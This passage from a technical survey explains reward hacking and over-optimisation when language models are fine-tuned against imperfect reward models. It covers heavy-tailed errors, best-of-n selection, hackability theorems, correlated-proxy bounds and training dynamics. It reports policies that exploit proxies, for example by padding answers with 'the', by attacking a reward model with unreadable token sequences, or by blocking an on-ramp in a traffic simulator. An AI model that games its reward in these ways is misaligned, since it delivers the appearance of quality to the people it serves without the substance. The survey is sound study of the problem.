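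The corollary also does not show that training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary penalty would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the divergence, and perhaps the true reward as well. They are more pessimistic about training that adjusts the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target. The policy can then raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it gains little by using its limited divergence to improve its answers. This is an informal argument about a toy model in which the quality of answers, the frequency of exploits and the severity of exploits can vary.

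The effect did appear in one artificial experiment, which trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and a KL target of 0.5. A reward model served as the true reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The policy first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual, and later filled its answers with the word while the proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, but the experiment did not do so.

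Light-tailed errors can lead to the opposite result. Theorem 4 states that if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, the expected true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 0. The last step of the printed proof assumes this conclusion, but the previous section gives another argument for it. Because the errors are independent, the expected true reward is the same as under tilting by the true reward alone, and it keeps growing as $\beta$ approaches 0 because the true reward has no upper limit.

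The argument works only if $Z$ is finite at every $t$, so the tails must be thinner than every exponential, a stronger condition than being light-tailed. For example, if the true reward is normal with variance 1 and the tail of the errors shrinks like $e^{-2x}$, the optimal policy no longer exists at $t = 2$, where the gain in true reward has reached only 2.

#### Selecting by a threshold

The same contrast appears without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which they raise without limit. If the errors are independent and their tail is both heavy and much heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward of the remaining responses returns to the base average. If the errors have a tail thinner than every exponential, the average true reward grows without limit, again provided that the true reward has no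 upper limit.

When the sum of two normal quantities is very large, both are usually large, but if one quantity is heavy-tailed, it usually accounts for the large sum alone. Suppose a response's score is its true reward plus an error, and the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors are normal with the same standard deviation, responses that score above 10 have an average true reward of 5.1, and those that score above 100 have an average of 50. If the errors follow the heavy-tailed distribution in the earlier example, the averages are 0.21 and 0.02.

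Simulations of best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 65,536 gave similar results. Kwa and colleagues drew the true reward and the error independently, and most of the error distributions had half the standard deviation of the true reward. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising as $n$ grew. In five of six combinations with heavy-tailed lognormal or Student-t errors, it began to decline at an $n$ between roughly 100 and 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never noticeably improved the true reward.

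Best-of-$n$ still does less damage than the policies in the table, because it cannot make a response more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the original policy. In the example with $S(x) = 1/x^2$, best-of-16 raises the average score from 2 to 7.1 at a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, and the average grows roughly with the square root of $n$.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024: an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the pieces of text that a language model writes). They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

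The smaller model's scores on random tokens were close to normal. Starling's scores on Llama's text were also close to normal, apart from a longer lower tail. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Llama's text is the more relevant test because the policies people fine-tune don't write random tokens.

Samples of this size cannot show how one-in-a-million responses are scored, so the researchers also used a gradient-guided method to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy could not exploit it without diverging far from Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only responses that score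 in the top 1 in about 600,000 of Llama's. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a better method might find some that are easier to exploit.

Later samples from other reward models agree with the finding of light tails, though the full distributions are often far from normal:

- *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that scores for a single prompt form two overlapping normal distributions, with three different reward models. Its illustration covers nine mathematics questions with 1,024 responses each.
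- *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fitted only the top 20% of scores. In nine further samples from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, a normal curve matched this part well, although the rest was skewed or had several peaks.
- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examined the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions had their longer tail on the low side.

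Findings from a few reward models may not apply to others. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' scores for one-token answers and found large differences in the scale and range of those scores.

Training against a reward model can also reach scores that ordinary sampling misses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They trained a small policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2 by sending it token sequences directly, without the prompt. The sequences did not have to be readable. Under a KL penalty, the policy's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attacked model's reward kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. The paper's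 theorems concern the score distribution under the *base* policy, so this experiment does not confirm their assumption. It does show that extreme scores exist outside the region that ordinary samples cover.

In another experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues made a proxy heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the responses, so it would not affect best-of-$n$. But under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, the gold reward now rose and then collapsed. The heavy tail may not be the only cause, because the transformation also enlarges all the differences between large scores, much as a smaller $\beta$ would.

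### When errors depend on quality

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward decline with more optimisation, although Theorem 4 seems to predict that more optimisation should keep helping if real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors depend on the true reward. Theorem 4 and both threshold results assume that the two are independent, though the first three theorems do not. They acknowledge other explanations, including undiscovered heavy tails and differences between OpenAI's reward models and open ones.

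Even if the proxy's errors average zero at every level of true reward, selecting for higher scores may not raise the average true reward without limit. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses with a true reward below −1 or above 1. For the rest, it has normal errors with mean 0 and a standard deviation that we take to be 2. Almost all the responses with very high scores are then mediocre ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of the selected responses approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because the better responses within the mediocre group need smaller errors to reach the threshold, but their conclusion that the true reward stops growing without limit still holds.

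A similar dependence appears in data from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more, so incorrect responses can dominate the very highest scores.

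Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ for correct and wrong responses. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct response by

$$\exp\!\left(t(\mu_c - \mu_w) - \frac{t^2}{2}\big(\sigma_w^2 - \sigma_c^2\big)\right).$$

When $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the first term dominates at small $t$ and the second at large $t$. Accuracy peaks at $t = (\mu_c - \mu_w)/(\sigma_w^2 - \sigma_c^2)$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that $t$, even without a heavy tail.

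For best-of-$n$, Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest-scoring wrong response catches up with the highest-scoring correct one near

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a difference in means of 1 and $\sigma_c = 1$, $n^\star$ is about 270,000 samples for $\sigma_w = 1.2$ but only 7 for $\sigma_w = 1.5$. Under tilting, the odds of a correct response can rise 3.1-fold in the first case and 1.5-fold in the second. The formula for $n^\star$ is an approximation for large $n$, so the 7 is only a rough estimate. In their experiments with real reward models, accuracy under best-of-$n$ often levelled off and in some settings fell.

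Their analysis also qualifies the warning about heavy tails. Even when the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed, best-of-$n$ keeps improving if the scores of correct responses have a heavier tail than those of incorrect ones.

### Accuracy among the best responses

Rewards with a fixed maximum have no heavy tail, but errors at the top still matter more than errors elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show this by measuring quality as a rank. The true reward of a response is the share of base responses that it beats, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The average true reward is then the win rate against the base policy. They assume that the proxy rearranges these values without changing their distribution. The KL divergence therefore depends only on $\beta$, and the win rate of the tilted policy is

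$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)},$$

where $q(u)$ is the true reward of a response with proxy reward $u$. The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ is largest at the top of the proxy scale.

The table gives the win rates that follow from this formula. In the fourth column, the proxy is correct for the best 10% of responses and puts the other 90% in reverse order. In the fifth, it reverses the order of only the best 10%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues study both kinds of error. The last column applies their formula to a third kind of error, in which the worst 1% of responses get the highest proxy rewards and the rest stay in the correct order.

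| β | KL (nats) | Perfect proxy | Correct only on the top 10% | Top 10% reversed | Worst 1% placed on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 66% | 45% | 66% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 49% | 80% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 64% | 89% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 95% | 84% | 92% | 78% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 97% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99% | 99% | 91% | 37% |

A proxy that misjudges 90% of responses gives a nearly optimal result at 2.9 nats. But with weak optimisation it makes the policy worse than the base policy, so accuracy at the top of the reward scale is sufficient only if training goes far enough. In the paper's own calculations, ordering the top 40% of responses correctly was enough to come close to the optimum.

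Zhang, Wang and colleagues write that the win rate collapses when the proxy is inaccurate at the top. By their formula, the win rate depends on which responses the proxy scores highest. Reversing the order of the best 10% of responses cannot push the win rate below 90% in the limit of strong optimisation, because even the worst of them beats 90% of the base policy's output. The severe decline in the last column comes from bad responses that receive top scores, although they make up only 1% of the base policy's responses.

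#### An experiment with rubrics

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether training improves when the reward better distinguishes among the best responses. Their rewards came from *rubrics*, weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, a smaller model checked which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. To refine a rubric, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two responses and had it add criteria that distinguished them. The pairs came either from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or from a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A final version used four pairs from a more varied set of strong models.

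They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the resulting models with Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model. They also measured how often the rubrics ranked two responses in the same order as GPT-4.1, both for pairs of high-quality responses and for pairs of lower-quality ones, counting ties as errors.

| Rubrics | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Agreement, high quality | Agreement, lower quality |
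|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One strong pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four strong pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four strong, varied pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one strong pair. The strong pair improved agreement on high-quality responses and slightly reduced it on lower-quality ones, and the trained policy still did better in both fields. The last two rows fit the theory less well, because win rates rose while agreement on high-quality responses fell slightly.

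In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs declined much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which is appropriate for a controlled test but provides little evidence about human preferences. The health policies' scores also rose on HealthBench, a benchmark with expert-written criteria, from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

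## Whether an imperfect reward can be safe to maximise

The harm in the examples so far came from particular kinds of reward error, such as a rare exploit with a very high score. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if any increase in its expected value is safe despite its errors. They prove that almost no unhackable proxies exist.

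Their definition compares pairs of policies. The proxy and the true reward are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\hat r] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r].$$

Otherwise they are unhackable. This is trivially true if one of the rewards gives every policy the same value, or if the two rank all policies in the same order, in which case Skalse and colleagues call them equivalent.

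Their example of a more useful case is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another by the proxy and lower by the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher by the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but lower by the true reward. Even the first proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Cleaning only the attic half the time and doing nothing otherwise scores 0.5 by both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward.

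### Why a single choice is enough for the problem

Language models sample their responses at random. Suppose a prompt has finitely many possible responses, and the probability of each response $y$ changes by $v(y)$, where the changes must sum to zero. The expected proxy reward then changes by $\sum_y v(y)\,\hat r(y)$ and the expected true reward by $\sum_y v(y)\,r(y)$, both of which are linear in $v$.

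Let $a(y)$ be the proxy reward minus its plain average over the responses, and let $b(y)$ be the same for the true reward. Subtracting the averages does not affect the two sums, because the changes add up to zero. Assume that neither reward is constant, write $|a|$ for $\sqrt{\sum_y a(y)^2}$, and let $c = \sum_y a(y)b(y)/(|a||b|)$, which is the correlation of the two rewards when all responses count equally. Now take a small step in the direction $v = a/|a| - b/|b|$. Per unit of step,

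$$\sum_y v(y)\,\hat r(y) = |a|\,(1-c), \qquad \sum_y v(y)\,r(y) = -|b|\,(1-c).$$

Whenever the correlation $c$ is below 1, this step raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The step is always available from a policy that gives every response a positive probability. The correlation equals 1 only if the proxy is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. So on the set of all policies, every other non-constant proxy is hackable.

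A proxy that ranks every response correctly can still be hackable, because it can give a higher expected reward to the worse of two policies. Suppose three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 1.1 and proxy rewards 0, 1 and 3. Moving 0.3 of probability from the middle response, half to each of the others, changes the expected proxy reward by $0.15 \times 3 - 0.3 = +0.15$ and the expected true reward by $0.15 \times 1.1 - 0.3 = -0.135$. The proxy exaggerates the advantage of the best response over the middle one, so it scores a gamble between the best and the worst above a reliable answer that is nearly as good as the best. With only two responses there is no such gamble, and a correct ranking of responses is enough to rank policies correctly.

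The definition does not depend on how large the harm is. If the reward error always lies within a band of width $w$, a change of policy that raises the proxy cannot lower the true reward by more than $w$. A reward model that was never wrong by more than a hundredth of a point would be hackable but nearly harmless. Real proxies seldom have such a bound, however. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports that several realistic tasks have states in which the proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts.

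### The general theorem and its exceptions

Skalse and colleagues prove their result for agents that take many actions in a changing environment. An agent's expected total reward is linear in its *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later times usually counting for less. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy sufficiently similar to it. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither is constant, they must be equivalent.

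The proof is short if agents may choose at random between two plans at the start and then follow the chosen plan throughout. Suppose the rewards are unhackable. Let one plan be the best under both rewards and the other the worst under both, and let $\pi_\lambda$ follow the best plan with probability $\lambda$ and the worst plan otherwise. Any policy $\pi$ then has the same proxy value as $\pi_\alpha$ for some $\alpha$, and the same true value as $\pi_\beta$ for some $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, $\pi$ would score higher than $\pi_{(\alpha+\beta)/2}$ on one reward and lower on the other, which contradicts unhackability. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

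An agent that makes a new choice at every step cannot always imitate such a coin toss. In a hallway, choosing left or right once and keeping to it is different from choosing again at each step. Skalse and colleagues therefore need a longer argument for these agents. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general proof that also covers agents with a wrong model of their environment. The idea resembles the one for a single prompt. If some small change of policy raises its value under one reward and lowers its value under the other, the pair is hackable. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two rewards rank the policies in that set in the same order.

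The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because each of these sets contains an open set.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. Theorem 2 states that every reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. To find one, we gradually change the reward until it reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal the two policies tie, and a reward that ties them contradicts nothing in the original ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, any reward that distinguishes them ranks them either in the original order or in the reverse order, so no such partner exists.

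If a model had to give one fixed response to our prompt, it would have three policies to choose from, and the proxy 0, 1, 3 would be unhackable. Fine-tuning is not limited to such policies, but it moves along a path. An infinite set with no open subset, such as a curve, can also be an exception to the theorem.

### Whether training takes the harmful route

The tilted policies for a given base policy and proxy form a curve. Along it, the true reward changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(r, \hat r)$, as the covariance condition states. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent draws from the policy, then

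$$\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r, \hat r) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[(r(Y) - r(Y'))\,(\hat r(Y) - \hat r(Y'))\big].$$

If the proxy ranks responses as the true reward does, then for any two responses the difference in proxy reward and the difference in true reward never have opposite signs. Their product is therefore never negative, so the covariance of the two rewards cannot be negative under any policy. Tilting the policy towards higher proxy reward then never lowers the expected true reward, however strong the optimisation and however much the proxy distorts the gaps between scores. This pair of rewards is hackable on the set of all policies but unhackable on the curve of tilted policies.

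We can compare the two routes from a base policy that gives the three responses with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

| | Probabilities | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Harmful move | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| Tilted policy, t = 0.63 | 0.14, 0.54, 0.32 | 1.49 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

The harmful move makes the worst response more common, which tilting never does. Tilting also raises the proxy reward almost four times as much as the harmful move does at the same KL divergence.

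The guarantee depends on reaching the tilted policy for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a training step may improve its answers to one prompt while worsening its answers to another. Suppose two prompts each have a bad and a good answer, with true rewards of 0 and 1. The proxy ranks the answers correctly for both prompts, but scores them 0 and 1 for the first and 0 and 10 for the second. A step that makes the good answer 50 percentage points less likely on the first prompt and 10 percentage points more likely on the second raises the total proxy reward by 0.5 but lowers the total true reward by 0.4.

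Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path optimisation takes, because they consider practical reinforcement learning too unpredictable. They acknowledge that this makes their definition of hackability strict, perhaps too strict. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. A hackable proxy leads to over-optimisation only if training moves to a policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses or weight pairs of policies by how likely training is to encounter them.

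### A good proxy as a correlated one

Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy to define both a reasonable proxy and a bad result. As Laidlaw explains in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, the base policy represents the behaviour that the designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or collected data on to train it. A proxy is *$\rho$-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward under the base policy is $\rho$, which must be positive to exclude absurd proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. They call the proxy hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

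By this definition, the proxy 0, 1, 3 is not hackable, because the policy that maximises it always gives the best response. The proxy in the earlier example with an ordinary response, a good one and an exploit is hackable. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.95 under the base policy, but the policy that maximises it always gives the exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) likewise describes the definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. The definition does not count some over-optimisation as hacking, since a true reward that rises and then falls halfway back to its starting point is still above the threshold.

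Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments, including a traffic simulator, a simulated insulin pump and the fine-tuning of a small language model. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy without a penalty reduced the true reward below the base policy's level. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward penalised long commutes. The trained cars blocked an on-ramp so that highway traffic could move freely, while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. For the language model, the score from a gold reward model fell from 16.4 to 9.2. Several of these environments were already known examples of reward hacking, and the researchers tuned the training settings to produce it. The results therefore support the definition as a description of known cases but do not show how often correlated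 proxies fail.

#### Deriving a guarantee

The correlation also yields a lower bound on the true reward. We consider a single prompt and rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, calling the results $z$ for the true reward and $\hat z$ for the proxy. We then split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a residual:

$$\hat z(y) = \rho\, z(y) + u(y).$$

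Under the base policy, the residual $u$ has mean 0 and variance $1 - \rho^2$, and it is uncorrelated with the true reward. Because its base average is zero, its average under another policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right) u(y) \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\,(1-\rho^2)}.$$

The inequality is that of Cauchy and Schwarz, which bounds an average of products by the root-mean-squares of the factors. The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, is the base policy's average of $(\pi/\pi_0 - 1)^2$. Averaging the split under $\pi$ and solving for the true reward gives Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1:

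$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat z] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}\right).$$

If the proxy increases by more than the residual can, the true reward must improve. The next table shows this bound for the exploit example, converted back to the original units.

| t | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.100 | 0.124 |
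| 2 | 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.265 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 17.8 | 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 105 | 1.12 | 0.162 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 343 | 1.46 | −0.295 | −0.293 |

The guarantee rises and falls with the true reward, so a developer who knew $\rho$ could have stopped near the peak without observing the true reward. The guarantee is unusually tight here because the exploit has both the largest residual and the largest increase in probability.

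#### What the guarantee requires

The first requirement is a reliable value of the correlation $\rho$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $\rho$ is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. But measuring the error or the correlation requires trustworthy quality labels, and a sample of base responses can miss a rare exploit. If the sample misses it in the exploit example, the proxy and the true reward agree on every sampled response, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the bound wrongly implies that every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

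The policy must also stay close to the base policy in chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when rare responses become common. Suppose fine-tuning raises a response's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 69%. The KL divergence is 5.7 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 4,760. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the proxy reward would have to rise by almost ten standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. This is why Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising chi-squared divergence in training.

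For every $\rho$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which the bound does not guarantee an improvement for any policy, even though some policy improves on the base policy by both rewards. One such case has a correlation of 0.5 and two prompts. For the first prompt, which appears two thirds of the time, the base policy is equally likely to give a good answer (true reward 1, proxy 1) or a bad one (true reward −1, proxy 0). The second prompt has only one possible answer, with true reward 0 and proxy −1. Always giving the good answer to the first prompt raises the true reward by 0.67, but the bound guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.49.

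The correlation is low because we pooled the prompts, and the proxy scores the second prompt too low, though the policy has no choice of response there. If we subtract from each reward its average on each prompt under the base policy, the gains stay the same, the correlation becomes 1 and the bound becomes exact. It is therefore better to measure the correlation within prompts, as it was for the covariance.

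For agents that act over many steps, the divergence must compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, rather than only their action probabilities, because small differences in those probabilities accumulate. If an agent leaves a good state with probability 2% per step instead of 1%, the KL divergence between the two choices is only 0.004 nats per step, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the agent can spend a third less time in that state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad class of penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in general. When a language model gives a single response to each prompt, the two comparisons coincide.

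### Rewards that leave something out

A correlation describes the size of the errors but not their source. Errors often arise because the reward leaves out some of the things that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such omissions make optimisation harmful.

In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once those are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes but omits at least one. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because otherwise the optimiser could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

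This need not be harmful overall, because gains in the included attributes may outweigh losses in the omitted ones. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which utility can fall without limit. For every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a *compact* set, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at or above that level. If this holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. If the compactness condition fails, there is some proxy and some path of optimisation that keeps returning to states with acceptable utility.

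Diminishing returns are the typical reason the condition holds. Suppose two attributes share a budget of 2, and each is worth the logarithm of what it receives. An even split gives a total utility of 0. If the proxy omits the second attribute and the first receives 1.99, the value of the first rises by 0.69 and the value of the second falls by 4.61. The optimiser would still move the remaining 0.01 to the first attribute, which adds almost nothing to its value but makes the loss on the second unlimited. If each attribute were instead worth exactly what it received, moving the budget between them would never change the total, and the omission would do no harm.

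Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As optimisation raises these two equally, utility climbs from 16 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The loss is limited in this version because diversity and well-being cannot become negative.

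The initial gain occurs because the proxy includes the attributes on which extra resources are at first worth most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining if they regularly update the proxy to cover the attributes on which extra resources are currently worth most, provided that optimisation is slow enough and wastes no resources. If optimisation may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. Their model has no base policy and no KL penalty, so it describes the end point of unrestrained optimisation, not how much a given amount of fine-tuning changes a policy. It also assumes that the attributes compete, whereas a model's answers might become both more accurate and clearer for a long time before a limit on their length forces a trade-off.

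Adding something to a reward can be as harmful as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a small reward for an intermediate step towards a goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward $M$, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can try again. Staying at the intermediate step gives an average reward of $M/20$, which is more than the average from repeatedly reaching the goal. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the intermediate step, one step short of the goal.

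## How training algorithms approach or miss the optimal policy

Training would end at an optimal policy if it ran perfectly and for long enough. Real training takes a limited number of small steps, so we also need to know which policies it passes through and how long it stays near each.

### The ideal case

Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable number, a *logit* $\theta_y$, for each response, and $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. *Policy gradient* methods move the logits in the direction in which the expected proxy reward rises fastest. For a table, this direction is

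$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]\big).$$

The bracket is the response's *advantage*, the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's current average.

*Natural policy gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the logits. For a table this removes the factor $\pi(y)$, so each logit changes by the step size $\eta$ times the advantage. The average score is the same for every response and cancels when we rescale the probabilities, which leaves

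$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\, e^{\eta \hat r(y)}.$$

After $k$ steps, the policy is the tilted policy with optimisation strength $t = \eta k$. Training without a KL penalty therefore moves along the same curve of policies we obtained by varying $\beta$.

With a penalty, the reward at step $k$ becomes $\hat r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi_k(y)/\pi_0(y))$. If the policy is on the curve at strength $t_k$, the logarithm equals $t_k \hat r(y)$ plus a constant, so the step adds $\eta(1 - \beta t_k)$ to the strength:

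$$t_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\beta)\,t_k + \eta, \qquad t_k = \frac{1 - (1-\eta\beta)^k}{\beta}.$$

For $\eta\beta < 1$ the strength climbs steadily towards $1/\beta$.

In the earlier example with an ordinary response, a good one and an exploit, the true reward peaks at 0.49 when $t \approx 2.84$. With $\eta = 0.1$, training without a penalty reaches this peak after about 28 steps. With $\beta = 0.25$, it reaches the peak after about 49 steps and then continues towards $t = 4$, where the true reward is 0.26. The penalty slows training and determines where it ends, but stopping training without the penalty early can produce any of the same policies. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their experiments.

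### Rare responses arrive late and then spread fast

Ordinary policy gradient keeps the factor $\pi(y)$, so a response's logit moves in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. In the three-response example, the base probabilities are 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 and the proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The exploit has about twice the advantage of the good response, but the policy gives the good response 99 times as often, so the good response's logit initially rises 47 times as fast.

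The table shows training with exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. Training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and the later times are approximate.

| Training time | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 0.17% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 10% | 90% | 0.10% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
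| 61 | 1.0% | 99% | 0.04% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3,600 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0.008% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 14,050 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 1.99 | −0.98 |

Almost at once, the policy comes to give the good response nearly every time, and the exploit falls to less than a tenth of its base probability. Because the policy gives one response nearly every time, the gradient is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Eventually the exploit becomes more common, and it rises from 10% to 90% of responses in about 13 units of time. Halving the exploit's base probability roughly quadruples the time before this rise.

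This path yields a different true reward from the tilted one at the same proxy reward. When the proxy reward reaches 0.85, the tilted policy has a true reward of 0.48 and a KL divergence of 1.36 nats from the base policy. Ordinary policy gradient reaches the same proxy reward with a true reward of 0.85 and a divergence of 1.55 nats. It optimises the proxy less efficiently, since it diverges further for the same proxy reward, but in this example the resulting policy is better for the designers.

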